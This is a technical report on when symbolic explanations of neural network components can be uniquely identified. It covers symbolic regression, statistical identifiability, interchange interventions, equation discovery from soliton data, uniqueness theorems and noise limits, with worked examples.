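# When several programs fit: the limits of identifying symbolic explanations of neural network components

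## What it means for an explanation to be identifiable

A neural network turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training on examples sets its weights, the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, so nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such procedures in terms a person can understand. Some look for symbolic explanations, which are formulas or programs proposed as descriptions of what a network, or one part of it, computes. Software now does much of the searching, and language models write some of the candidate programs.

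An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out every other candidate. Many formulas and programs can reproduce the same observations, so a candidate can match every measurement and still describe steps that the network does not take.

### Components and attention heads

A component is a part of a network that researchers explain on its own, such as a single neuron, a small block of layers, or an attention head. Attention heads are part of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position. Attention heads move information from one position to another.

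Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, split this work into two separable parts. For each position i, the head first computes weights A_ij, which add up to 1 and fix how much it reads from each position j. It then takes the vector x_j at each of those positions, multiplies it by two fixed matrices, and adds up the results:

output_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

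The weights A determine which positions the head reads, and the matrices W_O W_V determine what it copies from them. For instance, a head might read the earlier word "keep" whenever the current word is "in" or "at", and then raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay" as the next word. This makes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, but also the incorrect "keep in bay". Elhage and colleagues attribute this error to the separation of reading from copying, because what the head copies from "keep" does not depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at".

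An explanation may therefore cover only one of the two parts. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python programs for attention heads. The programs predicted A from the text, while the original matrices still did the copying.

### Searching for formulas

Symbolic regression is an automated search for a formula that fits data, trading accuracy against length. It searches over the form of the equation as well as its constants, whereas ordinary regression fixes the form beforehand, such as y = ax + b, and adjusts only the constants. One widely used tool is the open-source library PySR, which *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) presented to working scientists.

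PySR represents a formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and variables and constants at the tips, and measures the formula's length by counting the nodes. The formula 3.1y · (x² + 1), an example from *Symbolic regression for precision LHC physics* (2024), has nine nodes if the square counts as a power operator with two arguments. As Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) describe in *SymTorch*, PySR evolves several populations of expressions. It draws small random groups from them, copies the fitter members, and changes the copies by replacing an operator, adding or removing a branch, or swapping a branch with another expression. From time to time it simplifies the expressions and refits their constants. SymTorch, the package that Tan and colleagues built on top of PySR, applies this search to neural networks by recording a chosen component's inputs and outputs and looking for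 a formula that connects them.

What comes back is a list. It holds the best expression found at each length, and it traces out the accuracy–length frontier, or Pareto frontier. An expression belongs there, in the definition of *ASP-Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025), if no other has both lower complexity and lower error. Somebody still has to choose a point on it. PySR offers three rules. "Accuracy" takes the expression with the lowest loss (the measure of error). "Score" takes the one with the steepest improvement over its shorter neighbour:

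score_j = −log(loss_j / loss_{j−1}) / (length_j − length_{j−1})

"Best" also takes the highest score, but only among expressions whose loss is within 1.5 times the lowest. Suppose a search returns these four expressions:

| Length (nodes) | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | none |
| 5 | 0.100 | 1.15 |
| 9 | 0.020 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

The "accuracy" selection rule selects the expression with 15 nodes, and "score" selects the one with 5. "Best" excludes every expression with a loss above 0.027 and selects the one with 9 nodes. The reported explanation changes with the selection rule, even though the data and the search stay the same.

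This happens with real networks too. Tan and colleagues searched for formulas describing how a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, does four numerical tasks. For counting the ones in a string, the correct equation was not on the frontier. For addition, multiplication and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, the correct equations were on the frontier, but the selection rule chose longer ones. For multiplication, it chose x₁ · (x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)). Tan and colleagues interpret the extra terms as systematic errors that the model makes, which is reasonable because they were trying to describe the model's arithmetic, not correct arithmetic. But the sine appears partly because the search allowed sines.

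A search's hypothesis language is the set of operations and building blocks from which it can assemble candidates. The search cannot find an explanation that this language cannot express. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) tested this by running PySR on decoy terms chosen so that no expression could contain a term of the true equation. PySR still returns a frontier in such a case.

Description length is another way to weigh fit against simplicity. It is the number of bits (or nats, the equivalent unit for natural logarithms) needed to state a model and then the data given the model. A longer formula is better by this measure if it saves more bits on the errors than it adds to the statement of the model. This measures accuracy and length in the same unit, but the length of a formula still depends on the language it is written in. A sine takes more bits to state if it has to be built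 from sums and products than if the language includes it as a basic symbol.

### From statistics to explanations

The term "identifiable" comes from statistics and econometrics. Suppose y = a · b · x, and someone measures x and y as often as they like. They can work out the product ab, but they can never tell whether a = 2 and b = 3 or a = 1 and b = 6, because both pairs predict the same data.

Rothenberg (1971) worked out a general theory of such cases in *Identification in Parametric Models*. The study notes *Rothenberg (1971)* restate his definitions, which start from a "structure", a set of hypotheses that implies one particular probability distribution for the observations. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution. A structure is identifiable if no other structure in the collection under consideration is observationally equivalent to it. For models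 with numerical parameters, the standard condition, given by Basse and Bojinov (2020) in *A general theory of identification*, is that the map from parameter values to distributions is one-to-one.

This definition in effect assumes unlimited data, so sample size plays no part in it. According to the encyclopedia article *Statistical Identifiability*, no amount of observation can distinguish two observationally equivalent structures. The article adds that a particular quantity may still be the same in all the equivalent structures. The product ab is one such quantity, so data can determine its value even though they cannot determine the value of a.

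Rothenberg also gave a test for local identifiability, which means that no equivalent parameter value lies close by. Under mild conditions, a value is locally identifiable exactly when a certain matrix of derivatives, the information matrix, is nonsingular. In y = a²x, for example, a = 2 passes this test even though a = −2 fits equally well. The test doesn't carry over to programs, because they are discrete and have no smooth space of neighbours in which to take derivatives. To show that no other program fits equally well, one has to enumerate the alternatives or prove that none exist.

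Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, extended the term to neural networks. They call explanations identifiable if exactly one meets fixed standards of validity. Under their definition, explanations are rivals only if they share a goal and a way of simplifying the network, so a coarse description and a detailed one are not rivals. Two explanations conflict if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

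In this report, an explanation is identifiable when the evidence and the stated criteria leave exactly one candidate, up to differences declared irrelevant in advance. Different explanations that meet the same criteria on the same evidence are rival explanations. Almost everyone would call the difference between x + y and y + x irrelevant. The difference between x + x and 2x is less clearly irrelevant, because one is an addition and the other a multiplication, and that matters to someone who wants to know which operation a network performs. Irrelevant differences have to be declared in advance because otherwise any inconvenient rival could be dismissed as a notational variant. This usage differs from the statistical one only in that the evidence is whatever researchers actually have, so a shortage of data counts as a failure of identifiability, though one that more data could fix.

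Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined how interpretability papers support causal claims. They found that the papers tend to report a validation score, such as how well a proposed mechanism reproduces the network's behaviour, without stating the assumptions under which a high score would single out that mechanism. In their larger audit, coders found no section on such assumptions in any of the 30 papers, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so this is weak evidence about the full texts. In a smaller audit of ten papers, one coder searched the main texts and found partial discussion of the assumptions in six and a dedicated section in none.

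### Too few inputs

Rival explanations arise for four main reasons: too few inputs have been observed, the domain is too narrow to tell formulas apart, different algorithms can compute the same function, and the same algorithm can be in different locations. More input-output data can solve the first problem. It can help tell formulas apart only if it comes from outside the original domain, and it cannot show which algorithm is used or where it is located.

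The complete behaviour of a component with five binary inputs and one binary output fits in a table of 2⁵ = 32 rows. Each row can hold a 0 or a 1, so there are 2³² possible functions, about 4.3 billion. If researchers have observed 20 of the rows, the other 12 could each hold either value, so 2¹² = 4,096 functions fit the data perfectly. Each new row observed halves that number. If one of these functions then passes a test on six further rows, that is a respectable result, but 64 functions still fit all 26 observed rows.

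In statistics, the Rashomon set is the collection of models that fit the data about equally well. Here it has 4,096 members if we count functions and far more if we count programs, because many programs compute each function.

Restricting the hypothesis language can shrink the set without any new data. Suppose the search considers only parity functions, which report whether the number of ones among some chosen inputs is odd, and their negations. Any two of these 64 functions agree on at most 16 of the 32 rows, so at most one can fit 20 observed rows. That uniqueness comes from the restricted language. If the component computes a function outside the language that matches one of the 64 on those 20 rows, the search will return a single, wrong formula.

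One can observe all 32 rows, but not every input to a language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts, and any test set contains only a tiny fraction of them.

### A domain too narrow to tell formulas apart

The domain of an explanation is the set of inputs on which it is claimed to hold. Observing the whole domain fixes the function there, and it can still leave the formula open. Exclusive-or, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, has only four possible inputs. All of these formulas compute it:

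- x + y − 2xy
- (x − y)²
- |x − y|
- (x + y) mod 2, the remainder when 2 divides the sum

The first two formulas agree on bits because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Expanding the square gives x² + y² − 2xy, which on bits equals x + y − 2xy. Also, x(x − 1) is zero on every bit, so adding any multiple of it to any of the formulas produces another correct one. Infinitely many formulas therefore fit, even though the data already include every possible input.

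Separating the four formulas requires a distinguishing input, which is one where two rival programs give different outputs. At (3, 1), which is outside the domain, the formulas give −2, 4, 2 and 0, so this input separates all four. At (2, 1), also outside the domain, they give −1, 1, 1 and 1, so this input separates only the first formula from the other three.

A network trained on bits can easily be tested on (3, 1), since its arithmetic works on any numbers, but the result is harder to interpret. Training never constrained the network's behaviour there, so the output might match none of the four formulas. A researcher can then widen the domain and look for a formula that covers the new behaviour, or limit the claim to bits and accept that all four formulas are equally correct descriptions of input and output. In the second case, a preference for |x − y| over (x − y)² has to rest on something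 besides outputs.

### One function, several algorithms

Consider three bits a, b and c, and a component that returns 1 only if all three are 1. Two programs, each with two gates, compute this:

- Program P computes u = a AND b, then returns u AND c.
- Program Q computes v = b AND c, then returns a AND v.

The programs give the same outputs on all eight possible inputs. They differ in their intermediate computations, so the evidence that could distinguish them is inside the network.

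An intervention changes a value inside a network so that an experimenter can observe the effect on its output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define the basic kind as setting a variable to a constant instead of letting its usual rule determine it. An interchange intervention takes that constant from another run of the same network. The experimenter runs the network on a "source" input and records an internal value, then runs it on a "base" input with the recorded value substituted. The experimenter then checks whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts.

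Suppose the component has one internal value, which might be u or v. The base input is (0, 1, 1), which gives an output of 0, and the source input is (1, 1, 0). We copy the internal value from the source run into the base run. If the value is u, the copied value is 1 AND 1 = 1, and the base run then returns 1 AND c = 1. If it is v, the copied value is 1 AND 0 = 0, and the output stays at 0. This swap therefore distinguishes two programs that give the same output on every input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied the same technique to a network that adds three numbers, where a similar question arises about which two are added first.

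In practice, researchers run many swaps and report the proportion that come out as predicted, called the interchange intervention accuracy. As Geiger and colleagues observe, they can measure and alter every variable in a network exactly, which gives them an advantage over people who study brains or economies. But exact measurement does not guarantee a single explanation. A network may carry both u and v in different places, and each program will then pass its own test. Méloux and colleagues found perfect alignments for both algorithms they tried on one small exclusive-or network.

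### One algorithm, several locations

To test u at all, the experimenter had to decide which internal value might be u. That decision is a claim about location, and it can go wrong even when the algorithm is right. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that computes AND of two inputs. It has two hidden units, with rounded weights as follows:

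h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero, and it is right on all four inputs.

Swapping h₁ between two runs disproves the natural hypothesis that h₁ stores the first input, h₂ stores the second, and the last step combines them. When the base input is (0, 1) and h₁ is replaced with its value from the source input (1, 1), the output should be "true" under this hypothesis, since both stored inputs should now be 1. But h₁ is 0.60 in the source run and h₂ is 0.94 in the base run, so the last step computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the network outputs "false".

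It fails only because the experimenter looked in the wrong coordinates. The weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees. Rotating the hidden values back gives two new coordinates that equal the two inputs exactly, and swaps made in those coordinates always come out as predicted. Geiger, Wu and colleagues built distributed alignment search, a method that finds such rotations automatically. Transformers often have no natural set of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate the vectors that a transformer's layers pass along, together with the matrices that read and write them, without changing the model's behaviour.

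Searching over locations keeps a correct explanation from being rejected because the wrong location was tested, but it also gives incorrect explanations more chances to pass. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which changing the direction that seemed to encode a feature had the expected effect on the output, and activating a direction at right angles to it had the same effect.

Researchers also face the question of location when they look for a circuit, a subset of a network's units and connections said to carry out a given behaviour. Two circuits may carry out the behaviour equally well, and the full network's outputs can't distinguish between them because both belong to the same network. Researchers have to intervene on the network to tell them apart, and several circuits may still fit the results. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measured how often this happens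 in real models and found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

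## One wave that satisfies two equations

Researchers who recover physical laws from data ran into rival explanations before interpretability researchers did, and one of their standard examples is simple enough to work through by hand. It concerns a wave in shallow water. Let u(x, t) be the height of the water above its resting level at position x and time t. Write u_t and u_x for its rates of change in time and space, and u_xx and u_xxx for its second and third derivatives in space. The Korteweg–de Vries (KdV) equation describes long, low waves that travel in one direction:

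u_t + 6u·u_x + u_xxx = 0

One of its solutions is the soliton, a single hump that keeps its shape as it travels:

u(x, t) = (c/2) · sech²((√c/2)(x − ct − a))

Here c is the speed, a is the starting position, and sech is a bell-shaped function, 1/cosh. The hump has height c/2, so taller solitons travel faster.

The same soliton also satisfies a much simpler equation, the one-way wave equation u_t = −c·u_x. Any shape that moves at speed c without changing has the form u = f(x − ct). The chain rule gives u_t = −c·f′ and u_x = f′, so u_t = −c·u_x for every shape f.

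The equations agree here only because the soliton also satisfies u_xxx = c·u_x − 6u·u_x, which turns one equation into the other. For other waves, their predictions are very different. Under the one-way wave equation every wave travels at speed c, while under the KdV equation a tall soliton overtakes a short one.

Rudy, Brunton and colleagues (2016), in *Data-driven discovery of partial differential equations*, ran into this ambiguity with their method PDE-FIND. It starts from a library of candidate terms, such as u·u_x and u_xxx, and looks for a few that add up to u_t. Given one simulated soliton, it returned the one-way wave equation, which needs one term where KdV needs two. The preference for short equations, which is supposed to protect against overfitting, thus led to the wrong law. Given two solitons of different heights, PDE-FIND returned KdV, with coefficients about 1% off on noiseless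 data.

A second speed helps distinguish the two equations. *Discover governing differential equations from evolving systems* (2023) used solitons with speeds 5 and 1. Each soliton alone produced a one-way wave equation with its own constant, u_t = −5u_x or u_t = −u_x. No single one-way wave equation fits both solitons, but KdV does because the wave speed c does not appear in it.

Data from solitons at two speeds still fit equations other than KdV. A soliton of any speed also satisfies u·u_xx − u_x² + u³ = 0, as one can check by differentiating the soliton formula. Adding any multiple of the left-hand side to KdV therefore gives another equation that every single-soliton solution satisfies. These equations have more terms than KdV, so the preference for short equations rejects them, this time correctly. Data from a collision would also rule them out, because a wave with two humps does not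 satisfy this relation.

Heinrich, Seth and colleagues (2025) have since used equation discovery to recover an equation closely related to KdV from video recordings of solitons in a flume (*Rediscovering shallow water equations from experimental data*).

### When only one law fits

Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, turned the soliton example into a general theorem. (They print the term 6u·u_x with the opposite sign, which belongs to a soliton of negative height, but their argument does not depend on it.)

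Let g be the list of quantities that a law may use, such as (u, u_x, u_xx, u_xxx). A law is a function F of g, and it fits if u_t = F(g) at every observed point. Let V be the class of laws under consideration, and suppose that the sum and difference of any two laws in V are also in V. If a law F in V fits, then it is the only one in V that does if and only if no non-zero function in V vanishes on all the observed values of g.

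The proof takes two steps:

1. Suppose a different law G in V also fits. Then H = F − G belongs to V and is not the zero function. But F and G both equal u_t at every observed point, so H vanishes there.
2. Suppose a non-zero H in V vanishes at every observed point. Then G = F + H belongs to V, differs from F, and fits just as well.

For a soliton of speed c, the vanishing function is H = 6u·u_x + u_xxx − c·u_x. Each number λ gives a law, u_t = −c·u_x − λH. Setting λ = 0 gives the one-way wave equation, and λ = 1 gives KdV.

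H contains no u_t, so researchers can check for uniqueness before they look for a law, using only the quantities that the law may contain.

The closure condition excludes some classes that matter in practice. For example, the class of formulas with at most 20 nodes is not closed under addition, because the sum of two such formulas can have more than 20 nodes. A length limit can therefore leave a single candidate where the theorem would predict many, but that candidate may be wrong, as in the soliton example.

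### Why a richer language needs more varied data

A larger class of laws contains more functions H that might equal zero on the data. Scholl and colleagues worked out what the data must look like for four classes, each broader than the one before. Analytic functions, such as polynomials, exponentials and sines, can be written as a power series near every point. The examples in the table use only u and u_x.

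| Laws allowed | The law is unique exactly when | A wave that fails the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | no observed quantity is a fixed linear combination of the others | e^(x−3t), since u_x = u |
| Polynomial | no non-zero polynomial vanishes on the observed values | sin(x + t), since u² + u_x² = 1 |
| Analytic | no non-zero analytic function vanishes on the observed values | ln(x + t), since u_x = e^(−u) |
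| Continuous | the observed values come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of values | (x + 2t)·e^t, since u_x is always positive |

The sine wave satisfies u_t = u_x, and no other linear law in u and u_x fits it. If polynomial laws are allowed, u_t = u_x + u² + u_x² − 1 also fits. The last wave in the table satisfies u_t = u + 2u_x. This law is unique even among analytic laws, but not among continuous ones, because a continuous law can be changed where u_x is negative without affecting the fit.

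For continuous laws, the condition fails whenever the observations leave a gap. The distance H from a point to the nearest observation (or limit of observations) is continuous, zero on all the data and positive in the gap. For analytic laws, the condition holds if the observed quantities vary independently of one another near a single point. The soliton's four quantities cannot do this, because they all depend only on x − ct and so trace out a curve in four-dimensional space.

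Whether a law is unique depends on which quantities it may use, as well as which functions. If the law for (x + 2t)·e^t may also use u_xx, it is no longer unique even among linear laws, because u_xx is zero everywhere and can be added with any coefficient.

Scholl and colleagues also built a numerical test that puts each candidate term in a column of a matrix, with one row per measured point. If some combination of the columns cancels out, the matrix's smallest singular value is zero. For a soliton of speed 1, measured at 200 times and 300 positions, no combination of the columns u, u_x, u_xx and u_xxx cancelled out, so the one-way wave equation is the only linear law. When they added products of pairs of these terms, some combination did cancel out.

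Noise turns an exact zero into a small number, which makes the test harder to interpret. *Robust Identifiability for Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok, 2024) derives thresholds that sort cases into unique, not unique and undecidable. In its simulations of linear laws, the test recognised unique laws at noise levels up to about 10⁻¹, but non-unique laws only up to about 10⁻⁵. It is much easier to confirm that a number is far from zero than that it would be exactly zero without the noise.

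Better search methods don't remove the condition either. Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026) proved in *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data* that, with complete, noiseless measurements, their method finds a law that fits if its formula language contains one. If several laws fit, it finds one with the smallest penalty on its parameters. To prove that this is the true law, they also had to assume identifiability.

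### Sparse systems and chaotic systems

Many models of gene networks and social networks have the linear form dx/dt = Ax, where A_ij is the influence of variable j on variable i. A single trajectory almost always determines A when A is dense. *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus, 2025) shows that this well-known result does not extend to sparse matrices, in which most entries are zero.

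Suppose nothing influences x₁ and x₂, so they stay at their starting values of 3 and 1. Then x₁ = 3x₂ throughout, and the laws dx₃/dt = 2x₁ and dx₃/dt = 6x₂ fit equally well. Both have one term, so preferring short equations doesn't distinguish them, but a second run with different starting values could.

Casolo and colleagues found a sharp threshold for large random matrices with n variables. If the share of zero entries is clearly above 1 − ln(n)/n, almost every matrix is unidentifiable from any single trajectory. For 50 variables, the threshold is about 92% zeros. Real networks can be sparse enough to reach the threshold for their size. One network of 1,690 poplar genes has about 99.7% zeros, and its threshold is 99.6%.

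They then tested two estimators, a neural network and SINDy, the sparse regression method that PDE-FIND extends. Even among estimates that reproduced the trajectory well, the recovered pattern of connections was generally less accurate in sparser systems. This is a problem because researchers often assume sparsity so that they can interpret the result.

A trajectory that visits more states rules out more laws, and chaotic trajectories visit many. In *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) used the theorem to argue that discovery requires chaos. They proved that, among continuous laws, one trajectory can determine the law if and only if the system is topologically transitive, which means that some trajectory comes arbitrarily close to every state in the region. Most definitions of chaos include this property. They also proved that the Lorenz system,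 a classic chaotic model with three variables, is discoverable among analytic laws. Its trajectories fill out a set of dimension about 2.06, and a non-zero analytic function of three variables cannot vanish on a set of dimension greater than two.

Conserved quantities, by contrast, make a system's law harder to identify. If a system's energy stays at the value E₀ along a trajectory, then energy minus E₀ is a non-zero function that vanishes on all the data. No single trajectory of a frictionless pendulum can therefore determine which analytic law governs it. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* gives the example of a circular orbit, where the distance to the centre never changes, so inverse-square gravity and a linear spring can produce the same motion.

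Shumaylov and colleagues call chaos "almost necessary" for discovery within the continuous and analytic classes. They also note that a smaller search space, more trajectories or a known conservation law can restore uniqueness, so "discovery requires chaos" is too strong as a general claim.

*The Dynamics of Discoverability* tested the smaller search space directly. It took Lorenz-84, a model of the atmosphere with three equations, and varied a single forcing parameter. The same equations then settled to a fixed point, ran in a cycle or became chaotic. SINDy and PySR tried to recover them, and a score from 0 to 1 measured how many terms and coefficients they got right:

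- At the fixed point, neither method scored above 0.25 with any amount of data.
- On a small cycle, SINDy levelled off at about 0.64 and PySR at about 0.89.
- On a larger cycle and in all five chaotic regimes, both reached at least 0.99 with about 2,100 samples.

The methods did as well on the larger cycle as on the chaotic data. When they could use only the true terms, they also recovered the equations perfectly from the small cycle, but they still failed at the fixed point. This agrees with the theorem. With a short list of candidate terms, few functions could vanish on the data, so a modest cycle can rule them all out. If the law is assumed only to be continuous, there are so many such functions that only a trajectory that goes nearly everywhere can rule them all out.

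The same experiments give a reason to distrust prediction scores. SINDy still reached a held-out R² of 1.00 on two of the five small-cycle trajectories after every true term was removed from its library. R² is the share of variation a model accounts for, so these wrong equations predicted new data from the same trajectory almost perfectly.

### One conserved quantity makes many

Some searches look for a quantity that stays constant instead of a law of motion. For a frictionless oscillator with position x and velocity v, the energy is H = ½v² + ½ω²x². If H stays constant, so does every differentiable function of it:

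d/dt g(H) = g′(H) · dH/dt = 0

H², e^H and 7H − 3 are therefore constant too, as is the number 5, so a search that rewards only constancy cannot distinguish H from them.

This bears on one of the best-known early results in the field, Schmidt and Lipson's (2009) *Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data*, which applied symbolic regression to measurements of physical systems, including pendulums. The paper reported that the method found energy functions and other laws without prior knowledge of physics. For a pair of variables x and y, the method scored a candidate formula f by comparing the measured ratio dx/dy with a ratio computed from f.

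Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, objected that the published score for systems with more than two variables is the same for every formula. As they read it, the computed ratio is

(∂f/∂y + ∂f/∂x · dx/dy) / (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂y · dy/dx)

Taking the factor dx/dy out of the numerator leaves exactly the denominator. Wherever the ratio is defined, it therefore equals dx/dy, whatever f is.

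Since Schmidt and Lipson did find sensible formulas, Hillar and Sommer inferred that the pair had used a different score from the published one. The most likely version rewards H, but it rewards every function g(H) equally. Hillar and Sommer suggest that the search may have settled on H because it allowed only small expression trees. They also point out that this score encodes a consequence of Hamilton's equations, the standard equations of motion in terms of energy, so the search relied on prior physics. *Science* rejected their comment, and their account of the score Schmidt and Lipson used is a reconstruction, but their algebra about the published score is correct and easy to check.

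They proposed a stricter score, which requires ∂f/∂v = dx/dt and ∂f/∂x = −dv/dt. Under this score, 2H fails, and H² generally fails too. On Schmidt and Lipson's oscillator data, with candidates of the form αv² + βxv² + γx², the best values were α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 3, which is the form the energy should have. In a language that allows more expressions, others can still pass. For example, if the whole recording has energy E, then H + (H − E)² also passes, because the added term and its derivatives are zero wherever H = E.

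Whether H and H² count as competing formulas depends on what the formula is for. Both describe the same set of possible motions. But the energies of two separate pendulums add up to the total energy, while the squares of those energies do not add up to the square of the total. H² therefore fails if the formula must give a quantity that adds up across separate systems.

### Two features that always occur together

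Scholl and colleagues proved their theorem for differential equations, so applying it to a neural network is an inference. The inference is fairly safe, because the proof does not use derivatives and requires only a list of observed inputs, an output, and a class of formulas closed under addition and subtraction.

Consider a component with two input features. The feature x₁ is 1 if a text is in French and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if the text contains accented letters and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in the available data every French text has accented letters and no other text does. Then x₁ − x₂ vanishes on all the data, and the theorem implies that no formula for the component is unique, even among linear ones. If the output is 2 for French texts and 0 for the rest, all of these fit:

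- 2x₁: the component detects French.
- 2x₂: it detects accented letters.
- x₁ + x₂: it adds up two pieces of evidence.
- 2x₁x₂: it responds only when both are present.

More texts of the same kind would not help. A French sentence without accents, such as "Le chat dort", gives the input (1, 0), for which the formulas predict 2, 0, 1 and 0. A Spanish sentence with an accent gives (0, 1), for which they predict 0, 2, 1 and 0. Together, the two sentences distinguish all four formulas.

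If no such sentences are available, a researcher can set x₂ to 0 inside the network while keeping x₁ at 1. But if the features also occurred together throughout training, the result is as hard to interpret as the exclusive-or network's output on (3, 1).

Features that nearly always occur together are harder to spot. Suppose half of the texts are French, the true formula is 2x₁, and one text in a thousand has only one of the two features. The formula x₁ + x₂ is off by 1 on those texts and right on the rest, so its mean squared error is 0.001. The output has a variance of 1, so the wrong formula explains 99.9% of the variance.

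## Noise that hides the true formula

In the example of the French texts, the wrong formula x₁ + x₂ is off by 1 on one text in a thousand. With exact measurements, the first such text rules it out. If every measurement had a random error of about 1, nobody could tell from that text whether the formula or the measurement was wrong. The uniqueness theorem for differential equations doesn't settle such cases, because it concerns whether a second law fits the data exactly, and with noisy data even the true law doesn't. Researchers then have to look for the formula that describes the data best, and that may not be the true one.

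Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, measured how much noise it takes to hide the true formula. They chose two formulas with two input variables, calculated the outputs at random inputs between −2 and 2, and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. Then they checked whether a search given only these data would recover the formula's form. For one of the formulas, they generated 40 datasets of 100 points at each noise level and examined the rival formulas in detail.

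### Why a wrong formula can win

They compared formulas by description length, in nats. For a formula m with k adjustable constants and a mean squared error of E on N data points, it is

H(m) = (N/2) ln E + ((k + 1)/2) ln N − ln p(m)

plus a term that is the same for every formula. The first part is the cost of stating the errors. The second is the cost of stating the k constants and the noise level, which the search has to estimate from the errors. The last is the cost of stating the form, where p(m) is the probability that the form had before anyone saw the data.

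Their search program, the Bayesian machine scientist, bases p(m) on how often each operation occurs in a collection of formulas from Wikipedia, as Reuter and de Franca explain in *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression. The program repeatedly changes one part of an expression tree and keeps or rejects the change, favoring shorter descriptions. In a long run it visits each formula with a frequency proportional to exp(−H), so its samples show how plausible different formulas are.

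At low noise, none of the sampled formulas had a shorter description length than the true one. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues call this the learnable phase. From a noise level of about s = 0.6, a rival formula had a shorter description length in some of the datasets, and above s = 2 this happened in almost all of them, making the true formula unlearnable. Trivial formulas with hardly any operations, such as a constant, were almost absent from the samples below s = 2 but made up most of them above s = 3.

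We can see why by comparing the true formula with a constant. Let V be the variance of the true formula's values over the observed range, and let D be the number of extra nats needed to describe its form rather than a constant's. The true formula leaves a mean squared error of about s², and the constant leaves about s² + V. The true formula therefore needs (N/2) ln(1 + V/s²) fewer nats to describe the errors, but D + ((k − 1)/2) ln N more nats to state the formula itself.

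Suppose V = 1, D = 5, k = 3 and N = 100. The true formula and its parameters then take 5 + ln 100 = 9.6 more nats to describe than the constant. At s = 1, the true formula shortens the description of the errors by 34.7 nats, so its total description is much shorter. At s = 3, it shortens the description of the errors by only 5.3 nats, so the constant has the shorter total description even though it is wrong.

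The two formulas tie when the saving equals the extra cost. For large N, this happens at approximately

s = √(V·N / (2D + (k − 1) ln N))

In the example, the threshold is about 2.3 for 100 points and 4.3 for 400 points (2.2 and 4.2 without the approximation), so four times as much data allows almost twice as much noise. Because the threshold grows without limit as N grows, enough data can overcome any finite amount of noise, as long as the hypothesis language contains the true formula and the assumptions about the noise are right.

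This threshold is an upper bound because it compares the true formula with only one rival, the constant. The true formula cannot be learned once the constant has a shorter description, but a formula of intermediate length may replace it as the shortest description at a lower noise level. In the experiment, such rivals appeared at s = 0.6, and trivial formulas only at about s = 2. The bound was still close to the noise level at which recovery failed, for both formulas and for different sample sizes.

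Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues conclude that above the threshold no method can learn the true formula. This applies to someone who knows only the data and the probabilities p(m). A physicist with theoretical reasons to expect a certain formula would give it a higher p(m), which makes D smaller. In the example, reducing D to 0 raises the threshold for 100 points from 2.3 to 3.3.

With very few data, p(m) can determine the result almost alone. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, describes a search for the energy function of the field that may have driven the rapid expansion of the early universe. Only three measured numbers constrain this function. When the penalty on a formula depended on its number of nodes, the best formula was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))). When the penalty depended on resemblance to published theories, the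 best formula from the same operators was θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ).

Prediction scores do not show which phase a dataset is in. The selected formulas predicted new data about as accurately as the noise allowed, except near the threshold, where they did noticeably worse. At s = 5 and V = 1, for example, a constant has a typical error of √26, or about 5.1, compared with 5 for the true formula.

### Many rivals near the threshold

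A difference in description length corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, so a formula 3 nats shorter than another is e³, or about 20, times as probable. In symbolic regression, we can therefore define the Rashomon set as all the formulas whose description length is within a few nats of the shortest.

According to Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, this set is harmless in the learnable phase because its members all resemble the true formula. Near the threshold, it contains diverse formulas that give incompatible descriptions of the same data. They say this seems to be the norm with real data, although the three studies they cite come from their own group. Their remedy is to average the predictions of many formulas, which helps with prediction but explains little because the formulas are incompatible.

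They also tested PySR, with its default settings, on 10, 100 or 1,000 points generated from the line y = −2.3 + 4.1x with noise levels from 0.05 to 50. It found the line at low noise, but at high noise it returned formulas that followed the random scatter, even with many points. The Bayesian machine scientist generally found the line, and where it returned a formula that was too simple, the error was very small compared with the noise.

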